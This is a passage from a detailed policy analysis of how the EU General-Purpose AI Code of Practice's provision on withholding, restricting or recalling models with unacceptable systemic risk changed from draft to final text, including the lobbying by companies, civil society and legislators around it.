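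The Chairs also closed a gap in the December draft, whose conditions for stopping arguably did not cover models already in use. Under Measure II.1.2, the Framework gives conditions under which further development, "first or ongoing making available" or use of a model will not proceed. Because these conditions cover use, they also apply to a model the company runs only for itself. Companies that had released a model openly still did not need a plan for ending its supply, but they now needed one for ending their own use of it. Measure II.5.2 has no exemption for open models, so their providers would have had to do whatever was still possible.

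The Chairs also dropped December's second trigger for a stop, which was poor mitigation of risk below the unacceptable level. Instead, a company that finds a risk acceptable must "determine whether the residual systemic risk nonetheless warrants additional mitigation" before it proceeds. Many industries have a similar middle band, in which companies must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that this typically means reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Chairs gave no such test. A separate commitment on safeguards called for further reductions "as appropriate", which left the company to decide how much to reduce the risk.

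Staged release, by contrast, became more of an obligation. Measure II.5.3 would have required a company to "use best efforts to proceed in stages, as necessary". Simply stating that it did not stage its releases would no longer have been enough.

### Stopping during training

For models still in training, Measure II.5.2 requires little more than a new assessment before development proceeds. Measure II.2.2, which is outside the withholding provision itself, is stricter. Before training starts, signatories define milestones at which they will assess the model, such as every two- to fourfold increase in effective computing power. At each milestone, they assess whether, by the next one, the model could foreseeably reach a risk tier for which they lack adequate safeguards. If so, they must ensure that the safeguards "will be in place prior to the model reaching these systemic risk tiers".

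In the draft's cyber example, a company whose model is approaching that tier needs SL4 security first, which according to the example nobody has yet. A company that doesn't know how to build a safeguard can't ensure it will be in place, so it would have to stop training or change course before the model reached the tier. This is not explicit in Measure II.2.2, and the company decides what is foreseeable. But the measure leaves less room than Measure II.5.2 because it has no alternative like "otherwise address". Under the corresponding measure in December, a company whose model was approaching a high tier needed only more evidence before the next milestone.

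### How much "inform" weakens the promise

Taken alone, the word "inform" would allow a company to find the risk too high under its criteria, treat this as one consideration among several and still release the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes such an arrangement, in which thresholds "inform, but not determine" a decision. Crossing a threshold might then require a company to notify its board or run more tests, without requiring it to stop.

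But under Commitment II.5, signatories use the comparison "as specified in the Measures", and they have no such freedom under Measure II.5.2. If the risk is still unacceptable at the second assessment, the measure applies again, and so on. For an unreleased model, the company can end this cycle only by reaching a level of risk that it considers acceptable or by keeping the model off the market. In their note on the merger, the Chairs also wrote that companies take decisions "based on that comparison", and they used "based on" in the commitment itself in the final text (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). They probably never meant "inform" to let companies disregard the result.

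The word does make sense when the result is favourable. A company that finds a risk acceptable must still consider further safeguards and may hold the model back for commercial reasons, so the comparison alone doesn't settle the matter. The Chairs seem to have chosen one verb for both outcomes, though it is too weak for the unfavourable one. In a dispute, a company could have quoted the commitment against the measure, but the argument would have been poor because the recitals require signatories to interpret both in light of the Code's objectives, above all the effective assessment and mitigation of systemic risks.

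The March text is stronger than December's on this point. Measure II.5.2 requires signatories to follow the relevant steps as a minimum, so their duty to obey their own stopping conditions no longer depends on the general promise to implement the Framework. But the company still decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it wrote itself and could loosen, as it could under the December draft.

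### Benefits and competitors' models

The withholding provision in the third draft does not mention a model's benefits. The Chairs had already dropped the cost-benefit route in December. In March they also removed the encouragement to consider benefits when justifying a release, and focused the required reasoning on whether the safeguards were adequate. They wrote that this was a response to feedback about "the complexity of factors that may inform a deployment decision". Companies could still consider benefits in their own deliberations but would not have to report them, and large benefits alone could not satisfy Measure II.5.2.

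A company could still have tried to account for a model's benefits earlier, when setting its risk criteria. Measure II.1.2 does not expressly prevent a company from accepting a higher risk of cyberattacks in its Framework if the model also helps defenders. The company would have had to justify that criterion and show that it was in line with endorsed best practice. It would also have had to do so before the model was ready for release, in a document that the AI Office receives.

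Competitors' releases are not among the grounds for accepting a risk either, but they can affect whether a model needs external assessment before release. Under Measure II.11.1, a company can skip that assessment if its model is at least as safe as another model with systemic risk already on the market. The other model must have gone through the Code's process and met its provider's acceptance criteria, or have been on the market before 2 May 2025. It must also have no known serious flaws, and the company must have enough information about how it works. This last condition excludes most of competitors' closed models, but fully open-source models are presumed to meet it.

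A company that relied on this exemption would still have had to find its own model's risk acceptable, but with less outside evidence that might suggest it wasn't. The cut-off date makes this worse, since a model released before May 2025 could serve as the benchmark even if nobody had assessed it under the Code. As with benefits, the draft also does not rule out a company basing its criteria on competitors' models, for example by accepting any risk that models on the market already pose.

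### Justifying a release without performance indicators

Commitment II.8 requires a Model Report for every general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (GPAISR) that a signatory makes available on the market. Under Measure II.8.2, the report must contain "a clear chain of reasoning" with "sufficient justification that the systemic risk of the GPAISR is acceptable". The reasoning must include the safety margin. The Chairs had also asked for a chain of reasoning in December, but showing that risk was below the unacceptable tier was then only a "potential example" of how to justify a release.

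This is the best evidence against a loose reading of "inform". A company that released a model despite finding its risk unacceptable would have to give the AI Office, by the day of release, a justification that the risk was acceptable, which it could not honestly write. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment from a company that hosts openly released models, welcomed the greater transparency about release decisions, though it attributed this to Measure II.1.2.

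Signatories must state in the report the conditions under which their reasoning "would no longer hold", and update it after release if a material change undermines their conclusion that the risk is acceptable. Such changes include serious incidents, new ways of using the model and better methods of testing it. If a company could no longer justify its conclusion, Measure II.5.2 would again require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or otherwise make it safe. But the Chairs dropped their December proposal for a reassessment every six months, so a company that failed to notice a change, or judged it immaterial, could leave its report as it was.

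In the same draft, the Chairs removed all the performance indicators that the December draft had included. They wrote in the European Commission's text of the commitments that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that stakeholders should not expect indicators in the final Code. They explained in notes on individual measures that companies could meet many of the indicators on paper without reducing risk, and that some stakeholders had wrongly read the indicators as compulsory.

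Most of this loss mattered little for withholding, because Commitment 13 never had an indicator and the one for risk tiers was easy to meet. The indicators for the company's review of its own Framework were more useful. One was met if the company's check found that it had followed the Framework, and another if the Framework was as rigorous as those of other providers with similar risks.

The Chairs removed that check on adherence as well, after providers complained of paperwork. Instead, a company had to assess in each updated Model Report whether it had followed its Framework since the previous report. In the first report, which covered the decision to release, the company had to show that the risk was acceptable, but not that it had reached this conclusion in the way its Framework prescribed.

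The AI Office would have learned more before release than under the December draft. Within four weeks of notifying the AI Office that a model met or would meet the criteria for systemic risk, a signatory had to document the risk tier it expected the model to reach, any test results so far and its planned safeguards. The AI Office could then have seen that a model was expected to reach an unacceptable tier while the company could still change its plans. A company still did not have to notify the AI Office of a model it would not place on the EU market. If it put such a model into significant internal use, it only had to "consider" notifying the AI Office.

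## What companies, governments and civil society asked for (November 2024 to July 2025)

The companies that would have to follow the withholding provision wrote very little about it in public. Their detailed papers on the drafts deal mostly with copyright, paperwork and outside testing, while civil society groups and legislators wrote mostly about fundamental rights. Participants may have made more specific demands about withholding in their confidential survey responses or in meetings with the Chairs. In their published papers, they wrote more about the rules around the provision, especially which risks need a limit and who checks a company's judgement that its model is below that limit.

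### Industry papers in the German lobby register

The best evidence of what companies asked for comes from the German lobby register, which publishes papers that lobbyists send to the federal government and the Bundestag. It includes *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a seven-page response to the December draft marked "confidential" on every page. The paper says it comes from providers of general-purpose AI models but does not name the companies that endorsed it. Google's register entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024), shows that its German subsidiary sent the position paper to the ministry for digital affairs and transport on 25 February 2025.

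Microsoft also sent the economy ministry its own papers, a two-page one on the second draft on 10 February and a five-page one on the third on 8 April, according to its register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). The first paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, has a sentence about "overly detailed technical documentation expectations" that also appears in the joint paper. Microsoft was therefore probably one of the unnamed companies, or at least worked from the same text.

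In the joint paper, the companies complained that parts of the draft went beyond the AI Act, in particular on copyright, transparency, audits and the mandatory use of third parties in risk assessment. They also thought the reporting duties would take staff away from safety work, and that some measures were technically infeasible or would expose sensitive data. They discussed more than ten of the draft's commitments and often gave the exact clause they wanted removed, but they did not comment on Commitment 13, which contained the withholding provision, or on the risk tiers it depended on. The "red line" in the joint paper was about access for outside evaluators. The companies wanted them to test models only through the kind of interface customers use, without seeing the models' internal workings.

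Microsoft mentioned the withholding provision in its paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, but only as an example of overlapping text. It listed Commitments II.1 and II.5 among those that explain how to carry out assessments "to make deployment decisions", and asked the Chairs to streamline the whole section. It specifically suggested merging four other commitments. The final safety chapter is shorter, with ten commitments instead of sixteen, but still has a separate one on deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

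The companies left the provision alone, possibly because many of them had already made a similar promise at Seoul, the Code let each company set its own limits, and the Chairs had dropped the hint of outside authorisation in December. The companies also cared more about other chapters. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes a representative of a non-profit organisation who said that the industry had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared" to its resistance on copyright.

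The companies may still have disagreed with the provision. They could have raised it in their survey responses or in the provider workshops, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral were also invited to attend.

### Demands on neighbouring rules

The joint paper comes closest to discussing the withholding provision when it addresses models that a company uses only internally. The companies wrote that rules for such models would be disproportionate because the AI Act already places obligations on everyone who deploys AI. This argument is weak because most of those obligations concern AI systems with particular uses, and a dangerous model can run inside a laboratory without being part of any such system. The Chairs did the opposite in March and extended the stopping conditions to a company's own use of its model.

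The companies also objected to promising to follow AI Office guidance that did not exist yet. Under the December draft, that guidance could have covered the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The objection therefore affected who would set that level, although the companies made it in general terms and gave other examples. The March draft moved toward their position by tying companies' criteria less closely to the AI Office's guidance.

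The companies found the milestones for assessing a model during training too prescriptive, but the Chairs kept them and added a duty to have safeguards ready before a model reached the next tier. The companies also saw little need for a separate assessment before deployment if a provider had already dealt with systemic risks during training. The Chairs kept this assessment too, with good reason, because the later stages of development can change what a model can do. Microsoft made this point in April, when it wrote that post-training and evaluation give "a much clearer and more useful look" at a model's risks.

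The companies wanted to repeat evaluations after a model's release only when something material had changed, instead of every six months. Microsoft similarly asked for updates only after major shifts in a model's risk profile. The March draft adopted this approach, which spares companies from repeating tests when a model's risks have not changed but relies on them to notice any change.

Both papers also opposed the regular check on whether a company had followed its own Framework. In the joint paper, the companies asked the Chairs to remove the commitment entirely because the Model Report would already contain enough information. The Chairs removed it in March, citing providers' complaints about paperwork as one reason. For most other changes, the industry papers and the next draft show only that a similar request came before the change.

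### Outside assessors and early warnings

Companies and civil society disagreed most clearly about outside assessment, which matters for withholding because the assessor may find a risk that the company has missed or played down. On the day the second draft appeared, the trade association behind CCIA's *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) complained that the Chairs had revived mandatory third-party assessment after legislators had explicitly rejected it. In the joint paper, the companies wanted the Code only to encourage outside assessment, and only if two conditions were both met:

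- the company lacks the expertise or information to assess the risk itself;
- it cannot show that its model adds no risk beyond that of comparable models already on the EU market.

Google warned in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper for the German finance ministry, that mandatory assessments could create "bottlenecks" and expose intellectual property. In April, Microsoft cited Recital 114 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, which allows internal or external testing as appropriate. It added that the science of evaluating AI was "nascent" and that few outside experts could assess systemic risk at the model level.

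If the science is too immature to measure a model's dangers reliably, a company has less reason to trust its own conclusion that the risk is acceptable, and a second opinion becomes more valuable. The shortage of assessors is a better argument against requiring outside assessment, because a company could have to delay a safe model until an assessor became available. But the third draft already made allowance for companies that could not find one.

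The text moved away from the companies' position on outside assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed that the third draft made it harder for providers to exempt themselves. However, that draft only required outside assessors to look at the risks the provider had identified, so they might miss something important. The final Code kept the requirement for outside assessment, with exceptions.

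A second disagreement was about how early the AI Office should learn of a dangerous model. The third draft required an early report within four weeks of notification. Microsoft wanted the Chairs to remove this requirement because training would usually be unfinished by then, making the report "premature, incomplete, and misleading". It preferred to rely on each company's Framework and on the Model Report, due when the model goes on the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the Chairs to make information sharing before deployment more robust, which it said would improve the chance of finding and managing risks in time.

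Microsoft was right that an early report would contain a lot of guesswork. But under its alternative, the AI Office would often learn of a release decision only after the company had carried it out, too late to question the company's reasoning. A short early report followed by a fuller update before release would have met both concerns, though it would have required more paperwork. The final Code dropped the early report, which brought the text closer to Microsoft's position.

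Microsoft argued that the early report was unnecessary because signatories already promise to implement their Frameworks throughout development, which "should suffice" as a commitment to apply safeguards if a significant risk appears. Microsoft therefore treated the Framework, which includes the stopping conditions, as something a company has to follow in practice.

### Which risks need a limit

The third draft required an unacceptable tier only for the four risks on its mandatory list, so the argument over that list was also about which harms might require a company to withhold a model.

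The December draft listed large-scale discrimination as a risk. In the joint paper, the companies asked for it to be removed, arguing that it was not specific to a model's most advanced capabilities and was hard to measure in the model alone because it depended heavily on how someone built the model into a product. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had made this request in identical wording. In March, the Chairs moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies would only consider, and the campaigners concluded that the companies "got their way".

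That may be true, but the sequence of events does not prove it. The Chairs' stated reason in the draft was that other laws and the AI Act's rules on systems were better suited to such risks. They also refused similar requests. In April, Microsoft used nearly the same argument to ask that harmful manipulation be removed, but it stayed on the list in the final text.

Hugging Face went further and accepted only one of the four mandatory risks, cyber offence, as something developers could measure and reduce. It objected to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category, to harmful manipulation and to loss of control. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from the language models of the time, and called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario". It argued that without a scientific consensus, small and open developers could not prove they had been careful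 enough. Hugging Face suggested making these three risks optional, at least until a review two years later, but the Chairs kept them all.

The lack of consensus makes it difficult to write a measurable tier, and large companies with their own laboratories can more easily produce results that look convincing. But the purpose of setting a limit in advance is to prepare for capabilities that models do not have yet. If a company waits for proof of danger before deciding where to stop, that proof might come from a model it has already released.

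Civil society groups wanted the list to be longer. The clearest public comment on the withholding provision is in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. CDT welcomed the unacceptable risk tiers as "red lines", along with the requirement that providers consider "pressing the red button" on the most harmful systems. It called this an improvement on the second draft, although that draft had already asked for stopping conditions and a process for deciding. CDT did not mention the larger improvement in the March draft, which was that companies would also have to act when they found a risk unacceptable.

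CDT objected that this safeguard would not apply to fundamental rights as long as they remained on the optional list. This slightly overstates the problem, since a company that chose to treat discrimination as a systemic risk would have needed acceptance criteria for it. But a company could avoid that requirement by not selecting the risk. The draft asked companies to select an optional risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, which CDT thought would discourage them from looking for such risks at all.

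CDT also disputed the claim that discrimination has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. It cited research on how language models treat African-American English, which found that larger models can be better at processing the dialect and yet more prejudiced against it. For at least this kind of discrimination, researchers can measure a harm in the model itself and show that it grows with model size. The evidence is less useful for deciding when to withhold a model, because it does not establish how much prejudice is too much.

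Legislators made a broader argument a week later in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The signatories were seven current or former members of the European Parliament and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated the AI Act for the Spanish presidency of the Council. They wrote that it was "never the intention" to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. They cited EU case law under which only the legislature may set a law's essential rules, and asked Virkkunen to reject any Code that did not reflect the Act.

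The companies relied on the same principle when they complained that the Code went beyond the Act. Both sides believed that a code of practice could not change what the legislature had agreed, but they disagreed about what that was. The companies could also have argued that the withholding provision went beyond the Act, because Article 55 does not mention withholding, but neither the joint paper nor Microsoft's papers make that argument.

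In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a coalition of civil society groups supported the legislators and said that child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent should also be mandatory risks. The signatories opposed building the Code on companies' existing safety frameworks. They said only one of the frameworks the Chairs cited set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse content. They also feared that the Chairs were under "huge pressure" to reduce the Code so that more companies would sign.

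If the Chairs had accepted these demands in full, companies would have had to say in advance how much discrimination or damage to democracy would lead them to withhold a model. Neither CDT nor the legislators proposed such a level, and it would be hard to set one. A company can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but the model's effect on an election depends on many other people's choices. This suggests that restricting the model's use or changing the model would often be a better response to the risk than keeping it off the market.

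The final text partly addressed the critics' objections. The list of risks that every signatory must assess has the same four entries as in March, but signatories must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. If they identify such a risk, they must decide whether it is acceptable before they proceed.

### Who should set the limit

The provision's greatest weakness is that each company writes its own criteria, and few of the published comments address this. CDT praised the unacceptable tiers but did not ask for anyone other than the companies to set them. The civil society letter, whose signatories included the AI governance organisations The Future Society and Pour Demain, concerned the choice of risks and did not propose common thresholds or approval by a public authority.

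In its comments on the first draft, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy organisation, called for independent oversight and for risk assessments before deployment for all general-purpose models, including those without systemic risk. In its comments on the second, CAIDP counted thirty uses of "are encouraged" and asked for firm requirements instead. It also asked for independent evaluation and for companies to publish their risk assessments. These changes would have made it easier to challenge a company's decision but would not have given an outsider the power to stop a release.

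The withholding provision became firmer between December and March, changing from a description of stopping conditions to a duty to act. But CAIDP's request was general, and its comments on the third draft suggest that it was far from satisfied. CAIDP wrote that the requirements had moved "further away" from the spirit of the AI Act, and repeated its request to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to".

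The drafts moved in the opposite direction on publishing the companies' documents. The December draft encouraged companies to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports with sensitive parts removed. According to CDT, the March draft required publication only where it was necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, so keeping the documents private became the default. This matters more for the withholding provision than for most of the Code, because if a company sets its own limit and does not publish it, only the AI Office could notice from outside the company that the limit is too high.

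The Ada Lovelace Institute had a similar concern about companies setting their own standards. Its director, Gaia Marcus, wrote that the third draft relied largely on companies' existing practices and on international promises they should already be keeping. She thought it would, for now, be more useful for compliance than for "robustly raising the bar". She supported regular updates to the Code, which could make it stronger over time. She did not specifically mention the withholding provision.

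Marcus also wrote that the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, citing the narrower range of risks and weaker protection for whistleblowers. That is fair for those parts but does not fit the withholding provision well. Since the first draft, the Chairs had removed both the cost-benefit route and the hint of outside authorisation, which made the provision stricter about what companies must do but left the decision more clearly to them.

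### Campaigns against the Code as a whole

Other statements were too general to count as demands on withholding. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, and Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. In *AI Act Code of Practice*, a one-page paper for members of the Bundestag, Google called for a fundamental revision and warned of serious damage to Europe's competitiveness. In its paper for the finance ministry, Google criticised "legally and technically unsound safety requirements" without naming them, so it is unclear whether they included the withholding provision.

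Twelve European trade associations also thought the Code was too burdensome. In April 2025, they asked for a "balanced, effective and pragmatic" text in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*. According to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, they saw the third draft as progress but still found its reporting duties too cumbersome.

ACM Europe TPC, the European policy committee of a society for computing professionals, wanted the second draft changed so that the Code covered only how providers develop and release models, not what deployers do with them. This would have left most of the withholding provision in place, since it mainly covers development and release. But it could have made recalls harder, because a recall often has to reach the businesses that deploy the model.

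The companies' argument about delay bears directly on withholding, because a company that follows its own stopping conditions will sometimes release a model late. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the final Code, it was still worried about "steps that slow approvals", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model, so Google may have meant its own internal approvals or the assessments that come before them. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* estimated that AI could add 8 percent a year to Europe's economy by 2034 and stressed the importance of "prompt" deployment.

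That estimate covers the use of AI across the whole economy, so it is of little help in judging the cost of holding back one dangerous model while older ones stay available. On the other side, Marcus cited the research group Epoch AI's count of around 25 models covered by the systemic-risk rules at the time, and the drafters' expectation that the rules would affect only five to fifteen companies at any one time. She wrote that testing, monitoring and transparency would cost a small fraction of what these companies spend on computing power for training. But her comparison leaves out the income a company loses when it delays a model, which could be much larger than the cost of the tests.

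At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President JD Vance warned that EU regulation could "kill" AI. The US government joined the campaign against the Code in late April, when its Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing it. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the letter had arrived, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. Neither account mentions an objection to withholding.

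In July, European companies also called for a pause in the Act. A pause would have affected the provision more than any change in its wording, because it would have postponed the legal duties that the Code helps companies meet. The Commission resisted pressure from industry and the United States and kept 2 August as the starting date for the rules on general-purpose models (Gulf Today, *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta*, 2025).

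Some industry critics found the final text easier to accept. The German trade association Bitkom (2025) wrote on the day of publication that the Code was simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law, though it still objected to broad and vaguely worded testing duties. Google also thought the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals. Reuters reported in *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025) that Meta still rejected the Code.

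### The dispute over access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, argued in an investigation published on 30 April 2025 that large technology companies had used "structural advantages" in the drafting to weaken the Code. Their main evidence was the series of workshops in which providers met the Chairs without other participants. The reported list of invitees included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total.

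About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. For working-group meetings and plenaries, they had to submit questions beforehand on an online platform, where other participants could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions, but sources told the campaigners that it sometimes avoided controversial ones. During meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react only with emojis. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop, but got one only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were possible.

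The minutes of the provider workshops were another source of mistrust. The European Commission had promised to share them but never did, according to the campaigners' sources. Other participants therefore could not check what providers had asked for or answer their arguments, and nobody outside those meetings can tell whether the companies raised the withholding provision there.

Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered in the plenary, where hundreds of participants were muted, but this is less of a disadvantage for a company that can also speak to the Chairs directly.

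The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could contribute equally, through "the same channels". The claim about equal channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account of the process, which included dedicated workshops for providers. A better defence would have been that providers had their own workshops because they would have to carry out the Code. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

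Other participants complained about the speed of the work. The European Writers' Council criticised the procedure as flawed and favourable to industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). It had asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one, so its secretary general wrote down names from the screen during meetings to find possible allies. Deadlines for requesting time to speak about a document sometimes passed before participants had seen it. Small organisations, which often had only one or two people following the whole Code, were least able to cope with this.

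The campaigners also questioned the independence of the consultants who supported the AI Office. The contract went to Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank whose corporate members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. Wavestone had worked with Microsoft to introduce the Copilot assistant in French companies, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services. In June, the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman about Wavestone and Intellera, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

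According to the campaigners' sources, the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Their work on the comments gave them some opportunity to influence what the Chairs noticed among hundreds of submissions, but the campaigners did not show that the consultants had misrepresented any comment. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners interviewed, said that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, though they could compromise the consultants' independence.

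There is therefore good evidence that access was unequal, but limited evidence that this weakened the withholding provision. The best example is the Chairs' decision in December 2024 to drop the hint of outside authorisation in response to feedback from participants they did not name. But the duty to act on an unacceptable risk became stronger in March 2025, after two more months in which providers could meet the Chairs.

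The complaints continued until just before publication. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the process. Brando Benifei, who had signed the legislators' letter in March, and his fellow MEP Michael McNamara were less critical after the final text came out. They acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had put considerable pressure on the drafters, but thought the Code still balanced the concerns of industry and civil society, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

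## The final text: proceeding only if the risk is acceptable (July 2025)

Under the March draft, signatories would have used the comparison between a model's risks and their own criteria "to inform" the decision whether to proceed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the final text of 10 July 2025, dropped that wording. Under Commitment 4, signatories decide "based on" the result, and under Measure 4.2 they "will only proceed" if they have determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. No earlier version of the provision contained such a direct promise not to proceed. How much the promise restrains a company depends on how the company determines that risks are acceptable, which Measure 4.1 covers.

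### How a company finds a risk acceptable

A company first lists its model's systemic risks, including the four that the March draft had made mandatory and any others it identifies. In its Framework, it then defines risk tiers for each risk. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached.

The March draft would have let a company define a tier purely by expected harm, such as a number of deaths per year. The final text requires every tier to include capabilities, which makes the tiers easier to test. A company may still add harm estimates or information about how the model tends to behave. Tiers must also be measurable, which rules out vague definitions such as "gives serious help to terrorists". "Outperforms trained virologists at finding errors in laboratory protocols" could qualify if the company specified the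 test and the margin.

The December and March drafts required at least one tier to mark the level of risk that the company considered unacceptable. The final text replaced this with a requirement for at least one tier that the model has not reached. If a company defines three tiers for cyber offence and its current model has reached the second, the third tier satisfies Measure 4.1. If the next model reaches the third, the company must add a fourth, whether or not it considers the risk at the third acceptable.

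The Chairs presumably wanted companies to always be watching for a level of risk they had not yet reached. Measure 1.1 fits that aim. It requires a company's Framework to outline the safeguards needed once a model reaches each tier, and to estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier that any of the company's models has reached. But readers can no longer count on the Framework to label a tier as the point at which to stop.

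The company describes how it will use the risk tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies how this "ensures" that it is. The description could be as clear as a red line, for example if the company writes that it accepts the third tier only if outside testers fail to defeat its safeguards in 200 hours, or it could say only that the company will weigh all relevant factors. For risks other than the four mandatory ones, such as discrimination, a company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

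The decision must cover each risk and also the model's "overall systemic risk", which fills a gap in the March draft. One unacceptable risk is enough to stop a model, and several risks that are each just within their limits can also stop it when combined. The Chairs did not prescribe a method for combining them.

The final text does not define "acceptable". Its glossary describes acceptance criteria as those signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, and Measure 4.1 has signatories justify these criteria by showing that they ensure acceptable risks. This is circular unless something outside a signatory's own documents limits its choice. The March draft set such a limit by requiring signatories to align their criteria with best practices endorsed by recognised bodies or with AI Office guidance, whereas Measure 4.1 requires only that the tiers be "appropriate".

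The glossary defines a measure as appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means what providers of these models accept as working best, so it would become looser if all the large companies relaxed their limits together. The state of the art goes beyond best practice and includes research and governance, and the Framework as a whole must meet it. A company with much looser limits than its competitors would therefore find them hard to defend. Under the recitals, signatories are also to read the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance, through which the Office could influence the limits.

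When a company applies its criteria, it adds a safety margin, as in the March draft. The margin allows for gaps in the tests, later gains in the model's abilities, and the chance that people or the model itself will get around the safeguards. For example, if a filter blocks 98 percent of dangerous requests in a company's own tests, but users defeated the company's previous filters within weeks of release, the company cannot assume the 98 percent will last. The Chairs did not say how large the margin should be. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the vice-chairs, includes an appendix with a related rule that the more a company's finding depends on a particular safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it, including against people who are trying to break it.

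### The promise and its qualifying words

Under the final text, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, making it available on the market, or using it if they have found the risks acceptable. In the March draft, the duty to act began when a company deemed a risk unacceptable. A company with inconclusive tests had made no such finding, so it could have argued that the duty did not apply yet. It would have had to justify the release only later, in its Model Report. Under the final wording, the company must hold the model back from the start because it has not found the risk acceptable. This change will often matter, since many test results will be unclear.

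The company still decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. But it must do so "pursuant to Measure 4.1", so if it ignored its criteria or left out the safety margin, its decision does not allow it to proceed.

Signatories must also act if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they will soon be unable to find the risks acceptable. This partly serves the same purpose as the March rule on training milestones, which required companies to have safeguards ready before a model reached the next tier. If a model in training gets better at hacking at every check, the company cannot wait to act until the risk becomes unacceptable. The Chairs did not define "soon", and a company that is optimistic about its safeguards may not foresee a problem.

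The promise is hardest to apply to development. Taken literally, it requires a company to find the risk acceptable at every moment of training, but the full assessment is compulsory only before the model goes on the market and at certain points afterwards. Under Measure 1.2, the company runs "lighter-touch" evaluations during training, such as automated tests, at points it chooses, and carries out a deeper assessment if the results warrant one. The sensible reading is that a company may continue training as long as these lighter tests and its own forecasts give it no reason to doubt that the risk is acceptable. A halt to training therefore depends on tests that do not have to meet the Code's standards for rigour.

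If a company cannot find the risks acceptable, it "will take appropriate measures" to ensure that they "are and will remain acceptable" before it proceeds. Measure 4.2 lists three steps and joins them with "and":

- The company does not make the model available, restricts its availability, withdraws it or recalls it, "as necessary".
- It adds safety or security safeguards.
- It identifies and analyses the risks again and makes a new finding.

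A company could read "as necessary" in two ways. It could mean that the company must choose among the four acts, withdrawing a model when a restriction would be too weak. It could also mean that the company need do none of them if new safeguards alone will solve the problem. The second reading fits badly with the rest of the measure. Continuing to supply a model is a form of making it available, and the company has promised to proceed with that only if the risk is acceptable. It could therefore leave the model on sale while it installs a fix only if the risk stays acceptable. The final text also drops the March alternative for released models, to "otherwise address the systemic risks".

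Restricting a model's availability can be a minor step. The text gives "adjusting licenses or usage restrictions" as examples. A new licence term might be enough for a risk that comes from careless business customers, but it will not deter someone prepared to commit mass murder. Such a step complies with the measure only if the company can then honestly find the remaining risk acceptable.

All four acts concern the market, and none stops a training run or a company's own use of its model. The opening promise covers both, because the glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors". The Chairs did not bring back deletion, which had appeared only in the first draft. The European Commission's third draft required the Framework to set out the steps for ceasing to develop, supply or use a model and for falling back on another one. The Chairs left this plan out of the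 final list of what a Framework contains, so a company may be less ready to withdraw a model that many businesses depend on.

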